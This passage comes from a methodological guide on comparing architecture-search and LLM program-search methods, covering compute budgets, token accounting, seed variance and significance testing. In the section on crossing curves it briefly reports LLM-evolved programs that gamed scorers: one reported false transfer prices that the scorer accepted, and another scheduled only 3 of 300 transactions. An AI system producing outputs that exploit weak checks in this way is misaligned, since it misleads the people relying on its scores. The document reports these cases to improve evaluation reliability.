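After choosing a unit, researchers still have to choose a budget. A method that improves quickly and then stalls may win after two GPU days and lose after ten. Lindauer and Hutter recommend plotting performance against computation instead of reporting one point. Most search methods have a best candidate so far, called the incumbent, at every moment, so researchers can record what the method would have returned if stopped then.

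The score to plot depends on what the user wants. If the user wants only an architecture, researchers take the incumbent architecture at each point, give it the final training and plot its score, without counting the time for that training. Lindauer and Hutter call this the architecture identification variant of NAS. If the user wants a network that is ready to make predictions, researchers plot the score of the best model trained so far, without retraining it. This is the AutoML (automated machine learning) variant.

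The two variants can rank methods differently. In this invented example, method A uses weight sharing and must spend two GPU days training its chosen architecture from scratch. Method B trains every candidate in full and keeps the weights. The figures are test errors in percent.

| GPU days | A, architecture | A, trained network | B, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
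| 6 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.85 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

When only the architecture counts, A leads up to six GPU days and B leads from eight. A paper that reported a single budget would recommend A at four days but B at ten. When the user needs a trained network, A's results arrive two days later, so B leads at every budget.

The points on the curve should be test scores of architectures chosen on validation data. Jeong and colleagues plotted theirs this way and note that such curves can get worse as well as better. If the test error of a single run never rises, it's worth checking whether the researchers used test error to choose the best architecture so far. Jeong and colleagues' curves also showed when to change methods. The language model's own designs improved quickly and then stalled. Switching to an ordinary NAS method at that point gave a better result for the same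 total number of evaluations in several combinations of task and model.

*Evolution or Illusion?*, the largest study of crossing curves in LLM program search, compared the strategies EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve on five tasks. Oved and colleagues ran each strategy on each task with 40 seeds and 200 iterations per seed, where an iteration produces one candidate program. Papers usually use one seed, sometimes up to three, and keep the best result. With 40 seeds, Oved and colleagues could calculate the expected result for any smaller number of seeds by averaging over all possible groups of that size.

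Suppose four runs scored 1, 2, 3 and 6. The expected score of one run is their average, 3. The six possible pairs have best scores of 2, 3, 6, 3, 6 and 6, so the expected best of two runs is 26/6, or about 4.3. The best of all four is 6. Repeating the calculation with each run cut short gives the result for fewer iterations.

This table shows the expected best scores after 200 iterations on two of the tasks. The Cloudcast task is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions, and the Heilbronn task is to place points in a triangle. Higher is better on both. Cloudcast scores are multiplied by 1,000 and Heilbronn scores by 100.

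| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 seed | Cloudcast, 40 seeds | Heilbronn, 1 seed | Heilbronn, 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.955 | 3.523 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.931 | 3.388 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.039 | 3.498 |

The EvoX strategy rose from last to first on Cloudcast and from second to first on Heilbronn, though its final lead on Heilbronn was under 1%.

The Cloudcast reversal is less reliable than it looks. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-examined the logged runs and found that EvoX's best Cloudcast program had reported false transfer prices, which the scoring program accepted. Without that program, and over a smaller range of budgets, EvoX was about level with AdaEvolve. EvoX still improved far more than its rivals with extra seeds, but the false prices probably contributed to its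 first place. The Heilbronn scoring program properly checks the outputs it scores, so the Heilbronn crossing is more reliable, although small.

The best way to divide a budget also varied between methods. On PRISM, a task of scheduling requests to language models, EvoX made the best use of a tenth of the full budget with four seeds of 196 iterations each, while OpenEvolve did so with 36 seeds of 22 iterations each. Running each method once for 200 iterations would have suited EvoX much better than OpenEvolve.

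The rankings at one seed and at forty seeds can both be correct, because they apply to different budgets. Someone with enough compute for only one run is best served by the strategy with the best average single run. The usual protocol can't establish that average because it runs each strategy only once. Rankings of language models also depend on budget. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that model rankings changed with the number of tokens each model could generate, and recommends publishing them at several budgets.

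### Tokens, programs and dollars

*Evolution or Illusion?* gave every strategy the same number of proposals, or candidate programs. In the follow-up, Oved and colleagues counted the tokens each strategy used. Averaged over the tasks, one proposal took 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 33,900 with AdaEvolve. Over 8,000 proposals, that comes to about 184 million tokens for OpenEvolve and 271 million for AdaEvolve. On one task, the highest token count was 1.9 times the lowest.

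Independent sampling used a fixed prompt and took only 4,100 to 6,000 tokens per program. A search prompt also includes the program to improve and part of the archive of earlier programs, and both grow during the run. If the two methods generate the same number of programs, the independent sampling baseline gets about a sixth of the tokens. Counting model calls instead barely helps, because the calls also differ in size.

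When Oved and colleagues gave both sides the same number of tokens, the evolutionary strategies beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy, and by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on Heilbronn. Their table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the advantage of evolution is often an accounting artifact. After they removed invalid programs, the average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of proposals and 7% with equal numbers of tokens. Independent sampling had nearly stopped improving, so six times as many samples added little. The largest correction came from checking that the programs were valid. On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's score was 5.06 times that of independent sampling because its best program scheduled just 3 of 300 transactions, and the ratio fell to 1.02 when only complete schedules counted.

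The result also depended on the model, which was GPT-5 mini in those runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks, evolution kept an average advantage of 30% at equal tokens, and the token correction changed it by only one percentage point. Tokens are a fairer unit than proposals, but switching to them doesn't settle whether evolution is worthwhile.

Xu and colleagues built the token count into the experiment. For each of their 40 contest problems, they kept a ledger that added up the input and output tokens of every call, including calls that wrote notes or checked for novelty instead of writing a program. No new call could start once the total reached 600,000. They also recorded the total at the moment each program came back, which gives the average price of a tested program at any budget $b$:

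$$\text{price} = \frac{b}{\text{number of programs tested within } b}$$

| Search | Programs tested | Tokens per program | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 6,300 | 1,426 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 11,100 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 14,600 | 1,542 |
| ShinkaEvolve port | 27 | 22,200 | 1,402 |

FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own search method, improves a program in short series of revisions. It starts most new series from the best program so far and tries a different algorithm when progress stalls. It beat their reimplementation of ShinkaEvolve by 140 points and independent sampling by 116. Independent refinement, the simpler method that revises a program a few times and then starts over, did about as well.

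The port tested so few programs partly because archived programs filled almost half of each prompt. But token use was only part of the problem. In an earlier batch, the port tested 47 programs with 1.2 million tokens, while FlashEvolve tested 39 with 600,000, yet the port scored 108 points lower. Each program the port tested improved less on the previous ones than FlashEvolve's did.

These results have some caveats. Xu and colleagues wrote both the port and its competitor, and the port was still improving with extra tokens. They also developed FlashEvolve on ten of the 40 problems. On those ten it beat independent sampling by 260 points, against 67 on the other 30, a gap too small to distinguish from noise. Tuning a method can affect its score as well as its cost, so it's useful to report results separately for problems the developers never used.

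Methods that use the same number of tokens can cost different amounts. On a subset of ten problems, 600,000 tokens cost about $6.11 per problem for independent sampling and $3.56 for an earlier version of the port. Independent sampling uses short prompts, so more of its tokens are output, and providers charge more for output than for input. For $3.56, independent sampling would have had only about 350,000 tokens. The sixfold gap that Oved and colleagues found between a proposal and an independent sample would probably also be smaller in dollars.

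Oved and colleagues prefer to measure budgets in tokens because prices change. Logging input and output tokens separately lets readers apply current prices. Token counts still leave out the cost of running the candidates, which is trivial for a short program but can be most of the total cost when each candidate is a neural network that trains for an hour.

### The cost of a full curve

Measuring performance at many budgets can be expensive. In the study by Oved and colleagues, one strategy on one task took an average of 194 million tokens, so all 15 combinations took about 2.9 billion. They acknowledge that their protocol raises the financial barrier to this kind of research.

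But researchers can get much of the curve from runs they already planned to do. If the log records the time, cost and score of every candidate, they can replay it to find what the search would have returned at any earlier point. The follow-up study's main comparison required no new searches. Xu and colleagues ran FlashEvolve three times on each of ten problems, with 1.8 million tokens per problem, and used the same runs to get its average score at smaller budgets. The average was 1,407 at 150,000 tokens, 1,508 at 300,000, 1,557 at 600,000, 1,602 at 1.2 million and 1,672 at the full 1.8 million.

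A replay can't extend a curve beyond the longest run, and three runs are too few to estimate the best of forty. A replay can also understate what a method could do with a smaller budget, because a developer who knew that the search had to finish in half the time might have chosen a different learning-rate schedule or population size.

In NAS with real training, each point on the architecture curve also needs a final training. At 1.5 GPU days per training, five points for one CIFAR-10 search take 7.5 GPU days, nearly as much as the DARTS rerun. Points where the incumbent hasn't changed need no new training, and a table of stored results removes the need for training altogether. Researchers without the compute for more points should pick three or four budgets in advance, each about twice the previous one, and include the smallest budget at which someone would realistically use the method.

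## Repeat the whole experiment, because results vary from run to run

Two runs of the same method with the same budget rarely give the same score. If a method wins by 0.1 points, readers need repeated runs to know whether it would win again. Retraining one architecture with ten seeds repeats only the final training, not the search that found the architecture. Ten of the 12 NAS papers that Li and Talwalkar reviewed gave only the result of the best architecture, presumably from a single search.

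### Where the variation comes from

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. Many recipes also distort the training images at random or use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. Even with every seed fixed, a GPU may add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

Results also depend on choices made before the final training, including how the data is split into training, validation and test sets and how the hyperparameters are tuned on noisy validation scores. The search may return a different architecture each time, because it has its own random draws and starting weights. The table shows which of these sources of variation a repeat covers.

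| What can vary | New final training | New search and final training | New tuning, search and final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data order, image distortions, dropout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical noise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture the search returns | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperparameters that tuning selects | No | No | Yes |
| Examples in the test set | Only if redrawn | Only if redrawn | Only if redrawn |
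| GPU model and library version | Only if changed | Only if changed | Only if changed |

### How large each source is

In work outside architecture search, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured these sources separately (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). Their five tasks were classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, labelling each pixel of a photograph, judging whether a film review is positive, judging whether one text follows from another, and predicting how strongly protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. The experiments took about eight GPU years.

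For each source of variation in training, they changed its seed 200 times and kept everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew a training set at random with replacement, so that some examples appeared more than once, and drew the test set from the remaining examples. For tuning, they fixed all the training seeds and ran 20 independent rounds with each of three tuners, with up to 200 trials per round. The tuners were random search, grid search with slightly shifted ranges, and Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model of earlier results to choose the next settings.

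Resampling the data caused the most variance. Weight initialisation usually caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Tuning caused as much as initialisation on average, but researchers who repeat their runs typically change only the initialisation. The sources also interact, so their variances can't simply be added. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement on the same tasks.

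Most of the data effect seems to come from the limited size of the test set. If a network's true error rate is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent examples, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This formula roughly matched the variation that Bouthillier and colleagues observed on the three classification tasks. For a network with a 2.8% error on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, it gives a standard deviation of 0.16 points. That is larger than the ± 0.09 that the DARTS developers reported over ten final training runs, all scored on the same test images. For a 30% error on 250 test examples, it gives 2.9 points. When two methods are scored on the same images, part of this variation cancels out, so the formula overstates the uncertainty in their difference.

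Numerical noise was the hardest source to isolate. Bouthillier and colleagues ran each pipeline five times with each of five seeds, and also interrupted and resumed training, to check that the results were identical. This exposed many bugs. They never made the pixel-labelling task exactly repeatable, so they trained that network 200 times with all seeds fixed and measured the variation that remained. Different GPU models and versions of PyTorch, the library they used, also changed the results, so they fixed both. (The code settings that make runs repeatable belong with the released material.)

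### Why varying more sources gives a better average

It may seem sensible to hold as much as possible fixed so that the scores vary less. The scores do vary less, but their average is a worse estimate of how the method usually performs. Suppose that a single result has variance $\sigma^2$, and that a share $\rho$ of it comes from choices that stay the same in every repeat, such as the data split. Averaging $k$ runs reduces only the part that changes, so the variance of the average is

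$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k}$$

Bouthillier and colleagues derive an equivalent formula, in which $\rho$ is the average correlation between runs. As the number of runs $k$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but $\rho\sigma^2$ remains. Any number of such runs is therefore worth at most $1/\rho$ fully independent repeats.

As an invented example, suppose that the data causes 55% of the variance, and that initialisation, data order and tuning cause 15% each.

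| What the repeats vary | Share held fixed | Independent repeats that 10 runs are worth | Independent repeats that 100 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation only | 85% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Everything except tuning | 15% | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Everything | 0% | 10 | 100 |

Varying only the initialisation also makes the error bar too small. The ten scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.39σ, so the standard error would appear to be 0.12σ. The actual standard error of their average is about 0.93σ, more than seven times as large.

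The measurements showed the same pattern. Even on the task where varying only the initialisation worked best, 100 runs were equivalent to only about two independent repeats. When only the data varied, 100 runs were equivalent to two to ten repeats, depending on the task, and when everything except tuning varied, they were equivalent to two to 100.

Researchers avoid fully independent repeats because each one needs its own tuning. With 200 trials per round of tuning, 100 independent repeats take about 20,000 trainings, whereas tuning once and then doing 100 runs takes 300. Bouthillier and colleagues measured 1,070 hours for the independent repeats, about 51 times as long as the 21 hours for tuning once. Varying the other sources of variation between runs adds no compute, and on most of the tasks it brought the average from tuning once closer to the average from independent repeats.

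The 51-fold saving in time isn't always as useful as it sounds. The 100 independent repeats take 1,070 hours, or about 10.7 hours each, so two take about as long as 100 runs that share one round of tuning. On a task where 100 such runs are worth only two independent repeats, tuning twice would be just as good, if the times are similar there.

### Search seeds and training seeds

In NAS, the search is the most important thing to repeat, because it can return a different architecture each time. Li and Talwalkar ran random search with weight sharing six times on CIFAR-10. In each run, they searched four times, chose one of the four winning architectures, and repeated its final training ten times. The reported ± figure is the standard deviation over those ten trainings.

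| Run | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 ± 0.08% |
| 2 | 2.86 ± 0.09% |
| 3 | 2.88 ± 0.10% |
| 4 | 2.95 ± 0.09% |
| 5 | 2.98 ± 0.12% |
| 6 | 3.00 ± 0.19% |

The average of ten trainings in run 1 has a standard error of about 0.025 points, so a reader who saw only that run might think the method's error was known to within 0.05. Three of the five repeats were worse by 0.10 to 0.15. The ± 0.08 covers only the training seeds. Run 1 was also probably a little lucky, because its intermediate results helped Li and Talwalkar choose the settings that all six runs used. (Run 2 predates a fix to code that gave different results on identical reruns, but its result is in line with the others.)

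The six averages have a standard deviation of 0.065. If every search had found an equally good architecture, the training seeds alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.037. This suggests that about two thirds of the variance between runs came from the searches, though six runs are too few for a precise estimate.

Results vary far more between individual searches than between complete runs. When Li and Talwalkar used the DARTS settings for random search with weight sharing, the architectures from four searches had errors of 2.98%, 3.25%, 3.58% and 4.00%. A complete run keeps only the best of the four, which hides most of this variation, so a repeat of the method has to include all four searches.

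These figures also show how to divide compute between searches and final trainings. One run of four searches takes about 8.7 GPU days, including the choice among the winners, and each final training takes 1.5. The estimates above give the following standard errors for the method's average error:

| Design | GPU days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 89 final trainings | 142 | 0.054 points |
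| 6 runs, 10 final trainings each | 142 | 0.026 points |
| 9 runs, 5 final trainings each | 146 | 0.025 points |

Ten trainings per run work about as well as five. Putting everything into one run doubles the error and leaves no way to measure it.

### Rankings that change with the seed

Training seeds can also reorder the candidates within a search. Yang and colleagues drew 32 random architectures from the DARTS space and trained each one with two different seeds. An architecture's accuracy changed by an average of 0.13 points, and by up to 0.39. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, so about 26% of the 496 pairs of architectures swapped order.

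An average change of 0.13 points implies that the seed gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.12. Yang and colleagues sampled 214 architectures from the same space, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.23, so roughly a quarter of the variance came from the seed. A search that trains each candidate once and keeps the best will therefore tend to pick candidates that had a lucky seed, and the winner's score will usually drop when someone trains it again.

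This result also weakens some of the evidence about network depth. When Yang and colleagues changed the number of cells, the two rankings had a tau of 0.54, slightly better agreement than when they changed only the seed, so the changes in ranking that seemed to come from depth may be mostly noise. Depth still needs to be the same for every method, because it strongly affects accuracy itself.

Their comparison of eight NAS methods used eight search seeds but the same seed for every final training. This is a reasonable way to use limited compute, since each extra training run goes to a new architecture, but it can't separate the variation caused by the searches from the variation caused by training.

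### Seed audits from 2026

Results can also depend on the seed when every candidate is a variant of the same design. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined metrics used to compare sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and ranked them by 34 metrics. The best-scoring variant was different for every seed on nine metrics, the same for two of the three seeds on 16, and the same for all three on only nine.

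The nine metrics with three different winners are weak evidence on their own. If each winner were chosen at random from the four variants, a metric would have three different winners 38% of the time, so we would expect about 13 such metrics out of 34. Chanin makes the same point and relies instead on how much of each metric's variance came from the choice of variant. That share was clearly above chance for only seven of the 34 metrics, and four of the seven measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs its input. For one of the other metrics, 15% of the variance came from the variant and 68% from the training seed.

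Evaluation can be random too. Chanin scored one fixed autoencoder five times with different evaluation seeds. One metric averaged 0.800 with a standard deviation of 0.002, while another averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. A difference of 0.02 between two autoencoders would be convincing on the first metric but could easily be noise on the second.

Fine-tuning a language model can be just as unpredictable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training sets. They then retrained one configuration with new seeds, which changed only the initial values of the added weights and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had written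 down.

Sampling error on a test of that size is about ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that training variation is roughly twice as large. Their estimate is uncertain because it comes from only three runs on one model family. The standard deviation of the three scores is 4.4 points, but the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Still, many papers report only the sampling error, which here was probably the smaller of the two.

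The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary noise. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and its logic score fell by about 20 points. Other measurements barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise separately for each score they report. One accuracy effect of 6.9 points held up despite being smaller than the 7.7-point range, because it came from a comparison across 15 separately trained models.

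A few runs will often miss an occasional failure. If one run in five fails, there is a 51% chance that three runs include no failure. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran eight reinforcement-learning methods with 20 seeds each on eight simulated robot tasks that combine a goal with a safety limit. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. On two tasks, though, it was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs is therefore weak evidence that a task is stable.

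With ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, so the number of seeds needed depends on the task. It also depends on the size of the difference researchers want to detect.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Which steps to repeat depends on the claim. Showing that an architecture is good requires repeating its final training, while showing that a search method is good requires repeating the search, with a new final training each time. If the claim also covers the method's tuning procedure, each repeat should include new tuning. LLM program search usually has no final training, so each repeat is a complete new search.

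For a comparison of search methods, this procedure works well:

1. Hold the search space, training recipe, budget, code version and type of machine fixed.
2. Use new seeds in every repeat for the search, the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation, and record each of them.
3. Draw a new split between training and validation data in each repeat. Keep the benchmark's standard test set for the main result, so that others can compare with it. If the compute allows, add a second result with redrawn test sets.
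4. Within a repeat, use the same data split and data order for every method.
5. Tune each method once if repeated tuning is too expensive, and state that the results exclude that source of variation.
6. Include every completed repeat in the average, including the bad ones, and report the spread between complete repeats.

Step 4, called pairing, can save a lot of compute. Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With separate random choices, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.28. If shared choices give the scores a correlation of 0.5, this falls to 0.2, the same reduction as doubling the number of runs. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing wherever possible. Giving two different architectures the same initialisation seed doesn't help much, because their weights don't correspond, but it does no harm.

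Researchers with the resources for only one complete run can still estimate part of the uncertainty. The formula above gives the sampling error of the test set without extra training. If the pipeline already runs four searches, training all four resulting architectures in full shows how much the searches differ. Researchers can also repeat the winner's final training two or three times, which takes far less compute than another search. They should run these checks before any ablations, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise, because an ablation can't detect an effect smaller than the noise.

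They can also borrow an estimate from a similar experiment. The six runs of random search with weight sharing had a standard deviation of 0.065 points. If two methods both vary that much, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of about 0.09 points, so a 0.1-point gain over a baseline in one run each is very little evidence that the new method is better. This is a rough guide, because another method may be more or less stable than random search.

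A smaller experiment with several repeats is often better than a large one without any. Researchers could use a smaller dataset, fewer methods or a tabular benchmark, where repeating the search takes seconds. The methods may rank differently at full size, so a large run is still useful as a check. If a paper has only a single large run, it should report the score as the result of one run and leave open whether the method is better.

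## Decide whether the difference is real

Two equally good methods will almost never have exactly the same average score. Researchers need to know how large a difference chance alone would produce before they believe a difference is real. They should work this out before running any experiments, because it determines how many runs each method needs.

### How many runs each method needs

The standard formula for the number of runs per method is

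$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest true difference worth detecting, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score across complete runs. The formula assumes that both methods have the same $\sigma$. $z_\alpha$ depends on the significance level, the accepted risk of finding a difference between two equal methods, and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. $z_\beta$ depends on the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of size $\Delta$, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With these values, $n$ is about $15.7\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of runs needed.

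The six complete runs of random search with weight sharing on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.065 points. Each took about 24 GPU days, including ten final trainings.

| Difference to detect | Runs per method | GPU days per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 7 | 166 |
| 0.05 points | 27 | 640 |
| 0.02 points | 166 | 3,934 |

These numbers are rough because six runs give a poor estimate of $\sigma$. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.16, so detecting a difference of 0.1 points could take between 3 and 40 runs per method. With so few runs, a t-test also needs about one more run per method than the formula gives. The estimate of 0.065 applies to runs that average ten final trainings. With a single final training per run, $\sigma$ would be about 0.13, and detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take 26 runs per method.

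Noisier experiments need far more runs. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the same formula to language models trained further with rewards, whose scores had a standard deviation of about five percentage points between runs. Detecting a gain of five points takes 16 runs per method, three points takes 44, and two points takes 99. Verma notes that researchers can also lower $\sigma$. One training setup had a third of the standard deviation of another, which cut the runs needed for the same claim from 56 to about seven.

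*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) notes that too few runs can also exaggerate a real gain. Suppose a NAS method is truly 0.05 points better and each method has three runs with a standard deviation of 0.065. The difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.053, so the measured difference must exceed 0.104 to be significant at the 5% level. That happens only about 15% of the time, and whenever it does, the measured gain is at least twice the true gain.

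### Paired runs, sign flips and the bootstrap

Runs that share a data split and data order form a pair, and analysing the difference within each pair takes fewer runs than treating the runs as independent. The scores in this invented example are test accuracies in percent.

| Pair | Method A | Method B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.21 | 97.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 97.05 | 97.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 97.30 | 97.12 | 0.18 |
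| 4 | 96.98 | 97.01 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 97.26 | 97.17 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 97.15 | 97.01 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 97.10 | 97.05 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 97.19 | 97.04 | 0.15 |

Method A leads by 0.09 points on average. An ordinary t-test ignores the pairs, so it counts the variation that both methods share as noise. It gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is not quite significant.

A sign-flip test uses only the differences. If the methods were equal, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. Eight differences have 2^8 = 256 possible combinations of signs, and six of these give an average at least 0.09 away from zero, so the p-value is 6/256, or 0.023.

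The bootstrap estimates how uncertain the 0.09 is. A program draws eight differences at random, with replacement, from the eight in the table, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It averages them and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages runs from about 0.04 to 0.13, which is a 95% confidence interval for the mean difference.

Both methods are unreliable with very few pairs. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes claiming an improvement only if the bootstrap interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. Du tested this rule on small image and text classifiers, with three seeds for each version. The changes tested included label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, and word dropout, which hides some words during training.

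| Comparison | Average gain (points) | Bootstrap interval | Sign-flip p-value | Unpaired t-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, label smoothing | 1.82 | 0.37 to 2.62 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, label smoothing | 1.02 | −1.26 to 2.25 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| AG News, label smoothing | 0.64 | 0.46 to 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| AG News, label smoothing and word dropout | 1.03 | 0.76 to 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.003 |

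The rule never found a significant improvement because it couldn't have with only three pairs. Three pairs have eight combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/8 = 0.25, even for a gain of 20 points. (The 0.24 arises because Du's program samples the combinations at random.) Du nevertheless presents the lack of significant results as a useful guard against overclaiming. The rule needs at least six pairs, for which the minimum p-value is 0.031. Du expects it to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but the minimum for five pairs is 2/32, or 0.063.

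The bootstrap intervals, by contrast, are usually too narrow with only three pairs, because an average of resampled differences can't fall outside the range of the originals. We also can't tell from the study whether the t-test was wrong about AG News. In the control experiments, Du trained the same model twice with the same seed, so every difference was exactly zero and a false alarm was impossible.

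### The chance of winning a single run

A significant difference can still be too small to matter, because with enough runs any difference becomes significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating P(A > B), the probability that method A beats method B in one run, as the share of pairs of runs in which A scores higher. The probability is 0.5 for equal methods. They suggest 0.75 as the threshold for a meaningful improvement, because it separated published improvements from noise fairly well on their five tasks. If two NAS methods both have a standard deviation of 0.065 points and their runs aren't paired, 0.75 corresponds to a true difference of about 0.06 points.

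The number of runs per method depends on the threshold $\gamma$:

$$n \geq \left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\sqrt{6}\,(\gamma - 0.5)}\right)^2$$

Bouthillier and colleagues use a one-sided test at the 5% level and a power of 95%, which makes both $z$ values 1.645. With a threshold of 0.75, the test requires 29 runs. This falls to 17 if the power is lowered to 80%, and rises to 181 if the power stays at 95% but the threshold is lowered to 0.6.

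The decision uses a bootstrap interval for P(A > B):

- If the lower end is 0.5 or less, noise could explain the result.
- If the upper end is 0.75 or less, the improvement is too small to be meaningful.
- If the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75, A is better than B under the conditions of the experiment.

In the invented example, A wins seven of the eight pairs, so the estimate is 0.875. The bootstrap interval runs from 0.625 to 1, which passes the test. But if the methods were equal, one of them would still win at least seven of the eight pairs 7% of the time. The interval is too narrow with so few runs, which is a good reason to use the recommended 29.

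Bouthillier and colleagues used simulations based on their measurements to compare this rule with two common practices. Comparing single runs gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a gain as large as a typical published one, about two standard deviations, gave false positives under 5% of the time but missed about 90% of real improvements. Their rule gave false positives about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of real improvements.

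P(A > B) ignores how much a method wins or loses by, which matters when training sometimes fails. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) fine-tuned the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa to predict star ratings from reviews. XLM-RoBERTa won about 70% to 85% of comparisons on a single data split, but BERT had a slightly higher average because XLM-RoBERTa occasionally failed to learn. Someone who can spot and repeat failed training runs should prefer XLM-RoBERTa, while someone who trains many models unattended should look at the averages.

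### Repeated splits for small datasets

When a dataset is small, a fixed split leaves few test examples, which limits how precise a score can be even if researchers retrain many times. Cross-validation instead repeatedly splits the data into training and test parts, trains a new model on each split and averages the scores.

Eve and colleagues measured how much this helps by estimating how much larger a single test set would need to be to give an equally precise score. In simulations with 200 splits, the required size ranged from about five times larger for ridge regression, a simple linear method, to 15 times larger for a method that draws new random features each time it trains. On real images and text, 20 splits gave the same precision as a test set up to about 11 times larger. In every setting, precision was still improving at five splits, the usual textbook number when each split holds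 out a fifth of the data.

The gain from $K$ splits is roughly

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\omega}$$

where $\omega$ measures how much two splits repeat each other's errors. To estimate it, researchers take the examples that both splits held out, correlate the two models' errors on them and multiply by the share of data in the test set. If $\omega$ is 0.2, 20 splits are worth a test set 4.2 times larger, and further splits can't raise this above five. If $\omega$ is 0.05, 20 splits are worth 10.3. Three splits are enough for a first estimate, so researchers can decide early whether more are worthwhile.

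Cross-validation gives a better average, but testing for significance is still difficult because the splits reuse the same examples, so their scores aren't independent. In one simulation with ridge regression, averaging over 20 splits reduced the variance by a factor of only 4.1. A t-test that treated the 20 scores as independent would use a standard error about 2.2 times too small. In the comparison of BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, 20 splits put the two averages in the right order in 56% of repeats, compared with 24% for a single split, but this is still little better than a coin toss. NAS benchmarks usually have a fixed split and a large test set, so these results matter most for fields such as medical imaging, where datasets of a few hundred examples are common.

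### Several datasets and many tests

Researchers often test a method on several datasets to show that it works broadly. To compare two methods across datasets, they commonly use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of wins and losses. The Friedman test compares more than two methods by their ranks on each dataset. Both tests treat each dataset as one observation, and Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets. With five, the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.063 even when one method wins on all of them. For so few datasets, Bouthillier and colleagues point to a proposal by Dror and colleagues to require an improvement on every dataset, with a correction for the number of tests.

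Rank tests work better on large collections of datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, applies the Friedman test and then a follow-up test to each pair of methods. It shows the results in a critical-difference diagram, which orders the methods by average rank and connects those whose differences aren't statistically significant.

Running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. If eight methods are all equal to the baseline and each gets an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. With 40 tests it is 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so eight tests would each use 0.625%. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points with a standard deviation of 0.065 would then take 11 runs per method instead of seven. With hundreds of methods,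 the correction is so strict that the tests miss most real differences, and Bouthillier and colleagues accept that the choice of a winner is then partly arbitrary.

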